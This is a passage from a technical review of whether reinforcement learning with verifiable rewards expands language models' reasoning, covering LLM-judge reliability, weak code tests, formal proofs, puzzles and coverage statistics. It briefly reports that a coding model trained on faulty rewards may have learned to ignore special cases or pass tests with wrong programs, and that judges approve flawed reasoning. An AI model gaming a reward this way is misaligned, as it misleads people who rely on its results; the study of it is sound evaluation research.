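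In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues used AIME accuracy instead of the judge as the final test. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions that the base model, checkpoints from their own run, or DAPO-Qwen-32B had written for the DAPO training problems. Training on DAPO-Qwen-32B's solutions raised the base model's accuracy almost to that of DAPO-Qwen-32B, while training on the base model's own solutions helped only slightly. Even the DAPO-Qwen-32B solutions that the judge had rejected were useful for training.

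This is good evidence that RLVR changed more than the final answers. But it compares typical solutions by the two models, so it can't show whether the base model would occasionally write equally good ones. Also, among the solutions judged correct, the median length is 862 tokens for the base model and 2,266 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, so some of the benefit may have come from learning to write longer solutions.

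### How judge errors grow with K

CoT-Pass@K needs only one approved solution per problem, so a judge that is usually right can still inflate it badly. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem soundly but reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning at a rate g. If the judge approves a fraction f of these unsound successes, the chance that the problem counts as solved after K samples is

1 − (1 − gf)^K.

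The table shows this chance for g = 2% and K = 1,024, assuming that the judge wrongly approves 5% of unsound successes on each check and that its mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsound successes approved | Chance that the problem counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 64% |
| Any of three | 14% | 95% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 14% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Wen and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify repeated checks, noting that the error rate of the all-correct rule falls exponentially with the number of checks. But all three checks come from the same model with the same prompt. If the judge misses a flaw because the mathematics is beyond its ability, it will probably miss that flaw every time. If the checks always err together, the all-correct rule is no better than a single check. Even if the judge always misses the flaw in only 1% of these unsound successes,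 the problem still counts as solved at least 18% of the time under any of the rules.

Wrongly rejecting sound solutions lowers CoT-Pass@K less at large K, because a model that produces many sound solutions gets credit if any one of them is accepted. These errors matter when sound solutions are rare, as they may be for a base model on hard problems.

Judge errors could also favour the trained model because it gives more correct answers for the judge to approve by mistake. On AIME 2024, the trained model gave 15,644 correct answers and the base model gave 2,687. On Problem 5 of the AIME I, the trained model answered correctly in 483 samples, but gpt-oss-120b approved only one of them, and that approval could easily be a mistake.

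Discarding problems with five or fewer approved solutions gives a rough test of this. On AIME 2024, the trained model's total falls from 23 to 20 and the base model's from 15 to 11. On AIME 2025, the trained model's total falls from 23 to 16 and the base model's from 9 to 8. The trained model still leads by nine problems in 2024 and eight in 2025, so a few stray approvals can't explain the result, though a systematic preference for the trained model's style of solution could.

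Wen and colleagues inspected some of the judge's verdicts by hand. They looked at problems that a model occasionally answered correctly but for which the judge had approved no solution, and they agreed with the critical errors it had found. This check can catch wrong rejections, but catching wrong approvals would require reading approved solutions, especially on problems where the judge approved only a few.

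### How reliable the judges are

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tests the judging step by damaging solutions in known ways. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two small Qwen3.5 models, and made four altered copies of each. The problems came from AIME 2026 in English, Portuguese and Turkish, a 2026 Turkish olympiad and Portuguese national exams. Three judges checked every version three times, and the majority decided. They used the original prompt with two added lines about language. The table shows the percentage of solutions approved.

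| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the middle changed | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges approved measurably fewer solutions when a number in the working was changed. The two larger judges usually rejected a solution when only its final answer had been made wrong, but they approved more solutions when the working had also been altered to match the wrong answer. A judge that checked the mathematics should have approved fewer, because altering the working as well damages more of the solution. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved most of the wrong answers whether or not the working matched.

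The low sensitivity to altered numbers is a serious problem for a measure that is supposed to check every step, but it doesn't refute the AIME result. A sound solution with one altered number is still mostly sound, and a lenient reader might treat the change as a slip. The researchers also didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on each altered number. The rhombus solution fails in a much more basic way, and the judge rejected it. In CoT-Pass@K, the grader removes wrong final answers before they count, so the 71% doesn't directly affect the score, but it does suggest that the judge often approves a solution without working out whether it is right.

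Other tests have found weaknesses in reasoning judges, according to the same paper. Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning, and leading models accepted up to half of them as flawless. Mittal and Arike (2026) inserted errors into existing solutions and found that judges were far better at telling that a solution was wrong than at locating the mistake. ProcessBench and a similar benchmark, PRMBench, found that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, were weak at identifying the faulty step.

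CoT-Pass@K needs only a verdict on the whole solution, so a judge that can't locate an error may still be useful. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a solution about a tetrahedron, the base model swapped two squared edge lengths in a matrix and later stated the correct answer without deriving it. The judge detected the swapped values and reached the right verdict, even though it gave the wrong position for at least one of them.

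Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. On AIME 2025, the majority verdicts of Wen and colleagues' judge correlated with those of the two gpt-oss judges at 0.66 to 0.73 for the trained model's solutions and 0.76 to 0.78 for the base model's. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* objects that two judges may agree only because both respond to the final answer. That can't fully explain these correlations, because Wen and colleagues included only solutions with correct answers. But the judges could share other biases, such as a tendency to reject short solutions.

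Such a bias would lower the base model's score, because its solutions are much shorter. The judging prompt also lists missing steps as errors. In one MATH-500 example, the base model had to find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). It tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4, and correctly stated that this was the maximum. The judge rejected the solution because it gave no reason why other points couldn't give a larger value. The solution is clearly incomplete as a proof, though a more lenient reader might accept it.

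Some evidence suggests that the judge isn't very strict about omissions. When the researchers removed the last quarter of each solution and put the final answer back, the judge's approval rate fell by only 3 points. But these were long solutions by reasoning models, and the last quarter may have been mostly checking. A better test would have a judge mark short and long versions of the same argument.

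*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* also measured how much the judge changes the score on unaltered solutions. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as judge, Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge approved 62% of the older models' correct answers and 95% of the newer models'. The newer models may reason more soundly, or the flaws in their solutions may be harder for the judge to detect. Human grades for a sample of the solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

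Token limits also affect the comparison. A judge that runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict can't approve the solution, and a Gemma 4 judge ran out on 33 to 54% of its checks of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. In thinking mode, when the models write long chains of thought before answering, this could account for up to 93% of the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 measured with the Gemma judge. If long solutions are more likely to exhaust the limit, this puts RLVR models at a disadvantage.

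The study did not test DAPO-Qwen-32B, so it neither repeats nor overturns the comparison between that model and its base model. It did test Qwen2.5 models, the generation that Wen and colleagues studied, and judges rejected many of those models' correct answers. Four different judges gave average differences within two points of each other.

Mang and colleagues found a similar gap with a related measure, Verified Pass@N, for a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2024, its ordinary pass@N kept rising with more samples, while the verified score levelled off at around 64. They then trained with a reward model that scores the reasoning against a rubric written for each problem, and reported that Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Such a gain is most convincing if the verifier differs from the reward model, because training can also teach a model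 to produce flawed reasoning that the reward model scores highly.

### How much of the base model's coverage survives

Yue and colleagues checked chains of thought by hand and found at least one correct chain for five of six AIME 2024 problems that a base model had solved in less than 5% of samples. In the published counts, Qwen2.5-32B solved 17 AIME 2024 problems in less than 5% of samples, and gpt-oss-120b approved at least one solution for seven of them. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b approved at least one solution for five of 18 such problems.

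These shares are much lower, but they don't directly contradict the human count. Yue and colleagues studied a smaller base model and a filtered set of only six problems. They may also have accepted solutions that a machine judge would reject for missing steps. If human readers and the judge marked the same solutions, we could see how much of the difference comes from the grading standard.

Wen and colleagues' second pair of models fits the view of Yue and colleagues better than the first pair does. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is an RLVR-trained version of the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The two models showed no clear difference at large K on AIME 2024 and 2025, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what RLVR with answer rewards can teach. The claim that RLVR extends the reasoning boundary in mathematics therefore rests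 on a single pair of models.

Even for that pair, the lack of an approved solution doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. On AIME 2025, the trained model had approved solutions to 14 problems for which the base model had none in 1,024 samples. If the judge is right about those samples, the base model could still produce sound solutions to any one of these problems at a rate of up to 0.29% (at 95% confidence). More samples might turn up sound solutions to some of the 14, as they did when Yue and colleagues rechecked the four AceReason-Nemotron problems. But even if they did so for Problem 2 of the AIME I, RLVR would have raised the rate of sound solutions to that problem from at most 0.29% to about 96%, a more than 300-fold increase.

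## Tasks on which a lucky answer is unlikely

Checking the reasoning matters less when the grader rarely accepts wrong work. A program has to pass a set of tests, a formal proof has to satisfy a proof checker, and a logic puzzle can have billions of possible answers. Researchers have measured pass@k before and after RLVR on all of these tasks. In some experiments the starting model overtakes its trained version at large k, so lucky answers can't fully explain the crossover. In other experiments RLVR produces no crossover.

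### Opposite results on one coding benchmark

The code results are central to Yue and colleagues' reply to the guessing objection, since both RLVR-trained coding models they tested fell behind their starting models at large k. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite for models they trained themselves.

| | CodeR1-Zero | DeepCoder-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
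|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Training problems | 12,000 in code | Code | 49,000 in mathematics, then 8,520 in code |
| Test sets | LiveCodeBench v5, HumanEval+, MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v5 and v6 |
| Ahead at large k | Starting model | Starting model | RLVR model (to k = 64 on v5 and 1,024 on v6) |

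LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contest sites, and its v6 problems date from February to April 2025. On v6, AceReason-Nemotron-7B solves 44.1% of problems with one sample, compared with 34.1% for its starting model. The lead stays at about 10 points for every k up to 1,024. If RLVR had only made existing successes more frequent, the gap should have narrowed as k grew.

Chen, Yang and colleagues stress that v6 has a large answer space and good tests, so even many samples are unlikely to include a lucky success. On other benchmarks, starting models might catch up by guessing, which could explain the crossover there. But guessing can't explain the disagreement about code, because Yue and colleagues found their crossover on v5, where a lucky program is just as unlikely. Chen, Yang and colleagues found a lead of about 10 points on v5 as well, from k = 8 to k = 64.

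Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. DeepCoder-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With one sample per problem on v6, the starting model solves 47.9% of problems, DeepCoder 50.4% and AceReason 54.9%. AceReason-Nemotron-14B stays ahead of the starting model up to k = 64, but the starting model could still overtake it at larger k.

The AceReason recipe trained on mathematics before code, removed problems as the model mastered them, and gradually raised the limit on answer length. It also updated the model's weights only once per batch of samples. In early experiments, two or four updates per batch made the entropy of the model's output collapse after about 100 steps. Avoiding that collapse probably helped at large k, where varied samples matter most.

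Recall is unlikely to explain either model's v6 score. DeepSeek released the starting models in January 2025, before the v6 problems appeared, and Chen, Yang and colleagues removed benchmark problems from their training data by matching wording and web addresses. However, all the starting models in these comparisons were already tuned, and a base model might behave differently.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

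A program can pass every unit test and still fail on inputs that the tests don't cover. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how much this inflated scores on HumanEval, which averaged about ten tests per problem. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, altered these automatically to make about 1,000 more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

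One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The order happened to come out right on the original test inputs, but one of the new inputs exposed the mistake. Passing the original tests was an unsound success, but the program is nearly correct, so it is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a guessed number would be.

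The next table shows pass@k, in percent, for four of the 26 tested models, first with the original tests and then with the extended ones.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 18.4 → 15.1 | 39.8 → 34.8 | 66.8 → 55.8 |
| StarCoder-15B | 32.2 → 27.8 | 56.7 → 50.3 | 84.2 → 75.4 |
| Code Llama-34B | 52.0 → 43.1 | 82.4 → 73.7 | 95.0 → 89.4 |
| ChatGPT | 69.4 → 62.5 | 88.6 → 82.1 | 94.0 → 91.1 |

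For the two weaker models, the drop in points grows with k. For the two stronger ones, it is smallest at k = 100. A short calculation explains the difference. If s and g are again the probabilities of a sound and an unsound success, here a correct program and a wrong one that passes, weak tests inflate pass@k on a problem by

(1 − s)^k − (1 − s − g)^k.

Suppose g is 0.2%. If the model never writes a correct program, the inflation is 0.2 percentage points at k = 1, 18 points at k = 100 and 86 points at k = 1,000. If s is 2%, the inflation never exceeds 4 points and disappears at large k, because at least one sample is almost always correct. Weak tests therefore inflate scores most on problems that the model can't solve, and claims about hidden ability depend on distinguishing those problems from ones it solves only rarely.

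Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how the same weakness affects a user who keeps sampling until a program passes. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs and the extended tests to check them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong for weaker models. For some models the share was so large that unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

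The share of passing programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so programs that first passed after many attempts came mainly from hard problems, where a pass was more likely to be false. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A minority of problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

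*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. Both findings can be true if one concerns the share of wrong programs that pass and the other concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, a strong model might write 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, three of which pass, while a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, eight of which pass. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often (30% compared with 10%), but a passing program from the strong model is much less likely to be wrong (3% compared with 29%).

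Weak tests could therefore help produce a crossover. The starting model has the lower accuracy at k = 1, so a larger share of its passing programs may be wrong, and those wrong programs would raise its coverage at large k. Yue and colleagues reduced this risk by using the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. But HumanEval+ leaves little room for comparison at large k, because even in 2023 the best model that Liu and colleagues sampled 100 times per problem solved 92.5% of the problems.

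Weak tests can also damage training. Chen, Yang and colleagues examined DeepCoder's training problems and found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. When they mixed unfiltered problems from such sources into their own training data, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore special cases or to write programs that were too slow. DeepCoder is one of the two models that showed the coding crossover, so part of its lost coverage may come from faulty rewards. It is hard to say how much, since DeepCoder still improved on its starting model at k = 1.

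### Formal proof

Formal proof avoids the problem of incomplete tests, which can let a wrong answer pass. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write theorems and proofs in a programming language, and a program verifies every step. If the program accepts a proof, the argument is valid, so no judge has to read the reasoning.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement of the theorem, which may differ from the intended problem. For example, a faulty translation might assume both x > 2 and x < 1. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a trivial proof would pass. Two models that attempt the same statement still face the same task, but their measured coverage would overstate how many of the original problems they solved.

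He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested whether GRPO raises coverage in this setting. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs, and trained it on about 9,600 theorems, most of them translated automatically from ordinary mathematics problems. They then drew 512 samples for each of 200 held-out theorems. GRPO clearly raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but at large k the trained model scored below the starting model.

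Every success of both models is a valid proof, so this is the clearest evidence that a crossover can occur without unsound successes. The size of the gap at k = 512 is uncertain because the experiment had only one group of 512 samples per theorem. With 200 theorems, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 5 points.

He et al. traced the loss to the kind of proofs GRPO reinforced. Suppose training multiplies the chance of a correct proof by 1.2. If that chance was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays at almost 100%. If it was 1 in 512, pass@1 barely changes but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To raise coverage at large k, training therefore has to make rare correct proofs more likely.

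For 800 training problems, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which had become more probable after GRPO training. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely. The same bias appeared when they trained a small network to choose among 128 actions. Its pass@32 improved at the difficulty used in training but fell on harder versions of the task. GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely solutions, so they attribute the bias to how the optimiser updates the model.

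To fix this, they reduced the reward for common proofs. Each correct proof normally receives a reward of 1. Under the new rule, the most probable of 32 samples receives 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable receives about 0.99 if it is correct. Incorrect proofs still receive nothing. This substantially raised pass@k at large k but slightly lowered it at k = 1 and k = 2.

They then used this reward to train a model on a larger set of 11,000 theorems, making two passes over each batch of samples. They compared the trained model with the starting model and with DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version. MiniF2F is a standard benchmark of formalised competition problems. Results are percentages.

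| Model | Held-out theorems, k = 32 | Held-out theorems, k = 128 | MiniF2F, k = 32 | MiniF2F, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 83.1 | 47.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO version | 84.8 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| He and colleagues' version | 84.3 | 88.8 | 48.8 | 50.6 |

Both trained models have higher coverage than the starting model at k = 128. As with the two 14-billion-parameter coding models, the same starting model can gain or lose coverage depending on how it is trained. But the gains on MiniF2F are small, and DeepSeek has not released its training data, which could include some of the held-out theorems.

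The two projects also got different results from repeated updates on the same batch. These updates kept He and colleagues' model more varied, up to the point where training became unstable, but made entropy collapse in the AceReason experiments. He and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may explain the difference. On its own, that penalty stopped coverage from falling but didn't raise it much above the starting model's.

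Lean's checker rules out flawed arguments, but a model can still find a valid proof by luck, without a plan. Lean includes commands that search for a proof automatically, and a model might try several until one works, with little understanding of why the theorem is true. Most proofs in this experiment were short enough for that to be possible, since a limit of 512 tokens sufficed for more than 99.5% of the samples.

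### Logic puzzles with many possible answers

A zebra puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in nationality, pet, drink and so on. The solver must fill in the whole grid from a list of clues. With five houses and five attributes, there are 120^5 possible grids, or about 25 billion, so 1,000 random grids would almost certainly all be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues included newly generated zebra puzzles in the Guru training data and used GRPO to train the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on all six kinds of task in the data. Both trained models had higher pass@k than their base models on zebra puzzles. The smaller model's pass@k levelled off at around k = 32, while the larger model's kept rising over the whole range tested. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of the smaller model and its base model crossed at k = 64, but those of the larger pair never crossed.

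Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR taught the models a new skill because such puzzles are rare in pretraining data. In a separate experiment that supports this, training on any one of several domains improved results in mathematics, code and science, but results on logic tasks hardly improved without training on logic. They infer that RLVR mostly draws out existing knowledge in mathematics and is more likely to teach something new in logic.

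A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that the models learned the required answer format. The grader extracts answers from that format, so it can mark a correct solution in another format as a failure. In the paper's table of average scores, where a partly correct grid earns partial credit, Guru-7B scored 39.4 on zebra puzzles. Three other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0 or less.

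Poor deduction alone is unlikely to produce such low scores. A random grid for five houses gets one cell in five right on average, so a model that filled in grids at random should score about 20. The three models probably failed to give a readable answer most of the time, and the base model may have had the same difficulty. A worked example in the prompt would help test this. If the base model then solved many more puzzles, its low coverage would have been due more to the answer format than to logic.

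The decoding settings may also have lowered the base models' scores. Cheng and colleagues normally evaluated models with a top-p of 0.7, much stricter than the 0.95 that Yue and colleagues used. Looser settings improved the trained models' pass@k at large k. If the base models improved in the same way, the gap on zebra puzzles could be smaller or larger under other settings.

### Long agent tasks

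An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Even one success on a long agent task is hard to attribute to luck. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each step correctly would complete all 32 about once in 4 billion attempts.

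An agent can retry a failed step, so its chance of finishing by luck is higher than that. It might also find a shortcut that the designers overlooked and finish without all the intended skills. The record of the agent's actions can reveal both retries and shortcuts, and it is usually easier to check than a chain of thought because it shows which commands worked. Unless such a shortcut exists, a single completed attempt is strong evidence that the model can carry out the whole task.

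Ten attempts are much weaker evidence of how often it can do so. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, another ten attempts would have a 50% chance of including a success, while at the upper end they almost certainly would. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, this interval would correspond to a success rate of 92% to 99% on each step.

If the model had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have to rely on a similarly small number of attempts, and a model that fails every one may still be able to do the task fairly often.

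## Which problems each model solves

Two models with the same pass@k can solve different problems. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, gave 21 models 1,024 attempts at each of 181 hard competition problems. Two of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B and the second version of Nemotron-1.5B, are RLVR-trained versions of the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each solved 39 problems, for a pass@1024 of 21.5%. But the starting model never solved 11 of Nemotron's 39 problems, compared with six of DeepScaleR's. Since their totals are equal, each must have solved at least five problems that the other did not.

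A model's solvable set consists of the problems for which at least one of its n samples was graded correct. Two models can have the same solvable set but very different success rates. If one model has a success rate of 0.5 per sample on each of 20 problems and another has a rate of 0.005 on the same 20, both will almost certainly solve nearly all of them with 1,024 samples per problem.

### The lists from AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench

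Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved for two of their comparisons. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of these and no others. The four that only the base model solved were numbers 4, 11, 17 and 19 (counting from 0). For code, they listed results for LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450. The instruction-tuned starting model and its RLVR version both solved 19 of these, the starting model alone solved four, and the RLVR version alone solved one, number 430.

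Yue and colleagues describe the problems the RLVR model solves as nearly a subset of those the base model solves, which fits their view that RLVR mainly makes the model succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve.

Accuracy histograms, which count the problems at each success rate, show that RLVR increased the number of Minerva problems with success rates near 1 and reduced the number with rates around 0.1 or 0.2. It also increased the number at 0. Accuracy can therefore rise while coverage falls, because training pushes some problems towards a success rate of 1 and others towards 0.

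However, the histograms don't show how the success rate on each problem changed, and a measured rate of 0 may not be a true 0. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on Minerva. If RLVR cut the success rate on a problem from 10% to 0.5%, the measured rate would be 0 about half the time, even though the model would have a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 samples.

### How much chance can do

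If the base model and the RLVR model each have a 0.001 probability of solving a problem per sample, then with 1,024 samples each, there is a 41% chance that both solve it, a 13% chance that neither does, a 23% chance that only the base model does, and a 23% chance that only the RLVR model does. A list of solvable problems can therefore show a loss or a gain even when the probability of solving each problem is unchanged.

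A paired test counts only the problems that exactly one of the two models solved, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. On AIME 2024 the split is four to none. Four tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a real loss. The LiveCodeBench split of four to one is weaker evidence, since five tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. Pooling the two gives eight to one, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 4%. The pooled result is suggestive, but it combines two different pairs of models and includes only a short stretch of a longer benchmark.

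The number of successes on each disputed problem would be much more informative. If the base model solved problem 4 in 40 of its samples and the RLVR model never did, luck could not explain the difference. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give an exact test for such cases. Suppose two models each produce N samples, and there are c successes in total, all from one of the models. If the success rates are really equal, the chance that all c come from that particular model is

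C(N, c) / C(2N, c),

which is slightly less than 1 in 2^c for c of 2 or more. With N = 256, it is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3.1% for five. Seven successes bring it below 1%.

The simplest way to apply this is to set a stricter threshold, such as recording a loss only if the base model succeeded at least five times and the RLVR model never did. In the example with p = 0.001, this cuts the chance of a false loss from 23% to about 0.15%, and the chance stays below 1% for any value of p that the two models share. However, the threshold also excludes problems with only one or two successes, where hidden ability is most disputed. Labels should at least state the number of attempts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, a 2026 paper on using a teacher model to help with hard problems, calls a problem "N-unsolvable" if a model fails all N attempts, and reports that 147 of 2,000 competition problems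 are 64-unsolvable for Qwen3-1.7B.

A better way to handle rare successes is to resample both models on the disputed problems and compare only the new samples, because those problems were chosen for showing a difference in the old ones. Drawing 4,096 new samples per model on each of the four AIME problems would take about half as many samples as the original comparison. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each sample would then solve it at least once 98% of the time.

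Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, ran such a check on Countdown, a task where a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and followed 150 test problems through training. At step 275, the model still solved 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50. They drew up to 2,048 new samples for each of the 33 lost problems and recovered none, but they recovered all 33 matched control problems. The losses were therefore real, at least in the sense that the model's success rates on those problems had become very small. By contrast, all four of AceReason-Nemotron's apparent gains on AIME disappeared when Yue and colleagues drew more samples from its starting model.

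### What a subset would establish

If resampling confirmed the AIME result, and the base model could solve every problem the RLVR model could, then RLVR would have added nothing to coverage on those 30 problems at that number of samples. This would be evidence against the claim that RLVR had taught the model to solve new kinds of problem, provided that the benchmark contained such problems.

If the two solvable sets were unrelated, all 19 of the RLVR model's problems would fall within the base model's 23 only about once in 6,000 times. But some problems are easier than others for almost any model, so a weaker model from a different family might also solve mostly problems that the base model solves. The overlap would then be weaker evidence that the RLVR model's solutions come from the base model. A comparison with unrelated models would show how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty.

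A subset relation also does not distinguish between successes. For example, both Qwen2.5-32B and its RLVR version count as solving Problem 2 of the 2025 AIME I, although the base model answered it correctly only once and gpt-oss-120b rejected the reasoning behind that answer.

A problem that only the RLVR model solves doesn't prove that the model learned a new method either. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked for new reasoning steps on problems that an RL-trained model got right and its base model got wrong. Language models compared the correct solution with a failed one and identified steps that only one of them contained. One of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 50 pairs and upheld fewer than half of the claimed differences. Of the ten upheld steps from the RL-trained models, nine also appeared in other samples from the base models. A base model can evidently produce the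 decisive step and still fail to combine it with the rest of the solution. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on whether "ability" means producing the separate steps or the complete solution.

Length limits also complicate these comparisons. The same paper attributes between a tenth and a third of the gain from RL to problems that the base model never solved but on which some of its samples ran out of tokens. With a 64,000-token limit, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the RL-trained models solved.

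### MATH-Beyond, a benchmark built from failures

Base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with 1,024 samples per problem, which leaves few new problems for an RLVR model to solve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore built MATH-Beyond (ICLR 2026) from problems that open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with 1,024 samples.

They started with 53,682 problems from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, two collections used for RLVR training. They kept only problems with integer answers and removed multiple-choice questions and questions that referred to pictures, which left 34,515. Next, they discarded every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To catch wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the official answer in two attempts. After they removed overlaps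 with standard benchmarks, 184 problems remained. The final benchmark contains the 181 that at least one of the 21 models failed in all 1,024 samples. On 41 of these problems, all 11 models they classed as base models failed, including two distilled models.

These problems aren't necessarily hard for people. In one from the core set, Katie has a chocolate bar of five by five squares and wants only the centre piece. She repeatedly breaks the bar along a line and discards the part without the centre, and the task is to count the possible sequences of breaks. She makes one or two breaks on each of the four sides, and counting the ways to interleave them gives 6,384. GPT-5 rated the difficulty at 3 out of 10, yet the 11 models failed in more than 11,000 attempts.

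Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions and restricted answers to integers mainly to avoid grading errors. They had found seven ways common graders go wrong, such as reading only the last boxed answer when the correct one came earlier. The answers range from −3 to just over a trillion, with a median of 408, so about half are no harder to guess than a typical AIME answer. Requiring 1,024 failed attempts also tends to exclude problems whose answers a model often guesses. But no one checked the reasoning behind the trained models' successes, so some of their new solutions may be lucky guesses.

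The main measure is the expansion rate, the share of problems the starting model failed that the trained model solves in 1,024 samples. It was 5% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 8% and 10% for the two versions of Nemotron-1.5B, and 21% for Skywork-OR1-7B. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods only modestly expand what a model can solve. They report gains but not losses, which can be calculated from the published totals for all 181 problems.

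| Trained model | Solved by starting model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 66 | 6 | 33 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | 66 | 9 | 31 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | 66 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 82 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | 69 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 65 | 77 | 13 |

The last two models were trained on a stronger model's chains of thought instead of with RLVR, and they gained far more problems than they lost. The three RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters lost at least three times as many problems as they gained, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

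The expansion rate is hard to interpret because it is measured only on problems the starting model failed to solve. Some of these problems have small but non-zero success rates, so the same model would solve some of them in another 1,024 attempts, giving a positive expansion rate without any training. The number it would solve depends on how success rates are distributed near zero. If the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to k^(−α), doubling the number of samples solves a fraction 1 − 2^(−α) of the remaining problems, which is 7% for α = 0.1 and 19% for α = 0.3. Expansion rates of 5 to 21% are therefore compatible with no expansion.

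The losses help show whether the gains reflect a real change, because an unchanged model would on average lose as many problems as it gained. Skywork gained 21 and lost 25, which is close to that pattern. Borderline problems should be common in this comparison, since Skywork's starting model had already failed all 16 attempts at every problem in the benchmark. Skywork may still have learned to solve some new problems and lost the ability to solve others, but resampling alone could produce similar totals.

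A direct control would rerun the starting model on the problems it failed and report its expansion rate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users of the benchmark to re-evaluate the base model before training, expecting a score near zero. Subtracting that score from the trained model's would remove the bias.

### Following problems through training

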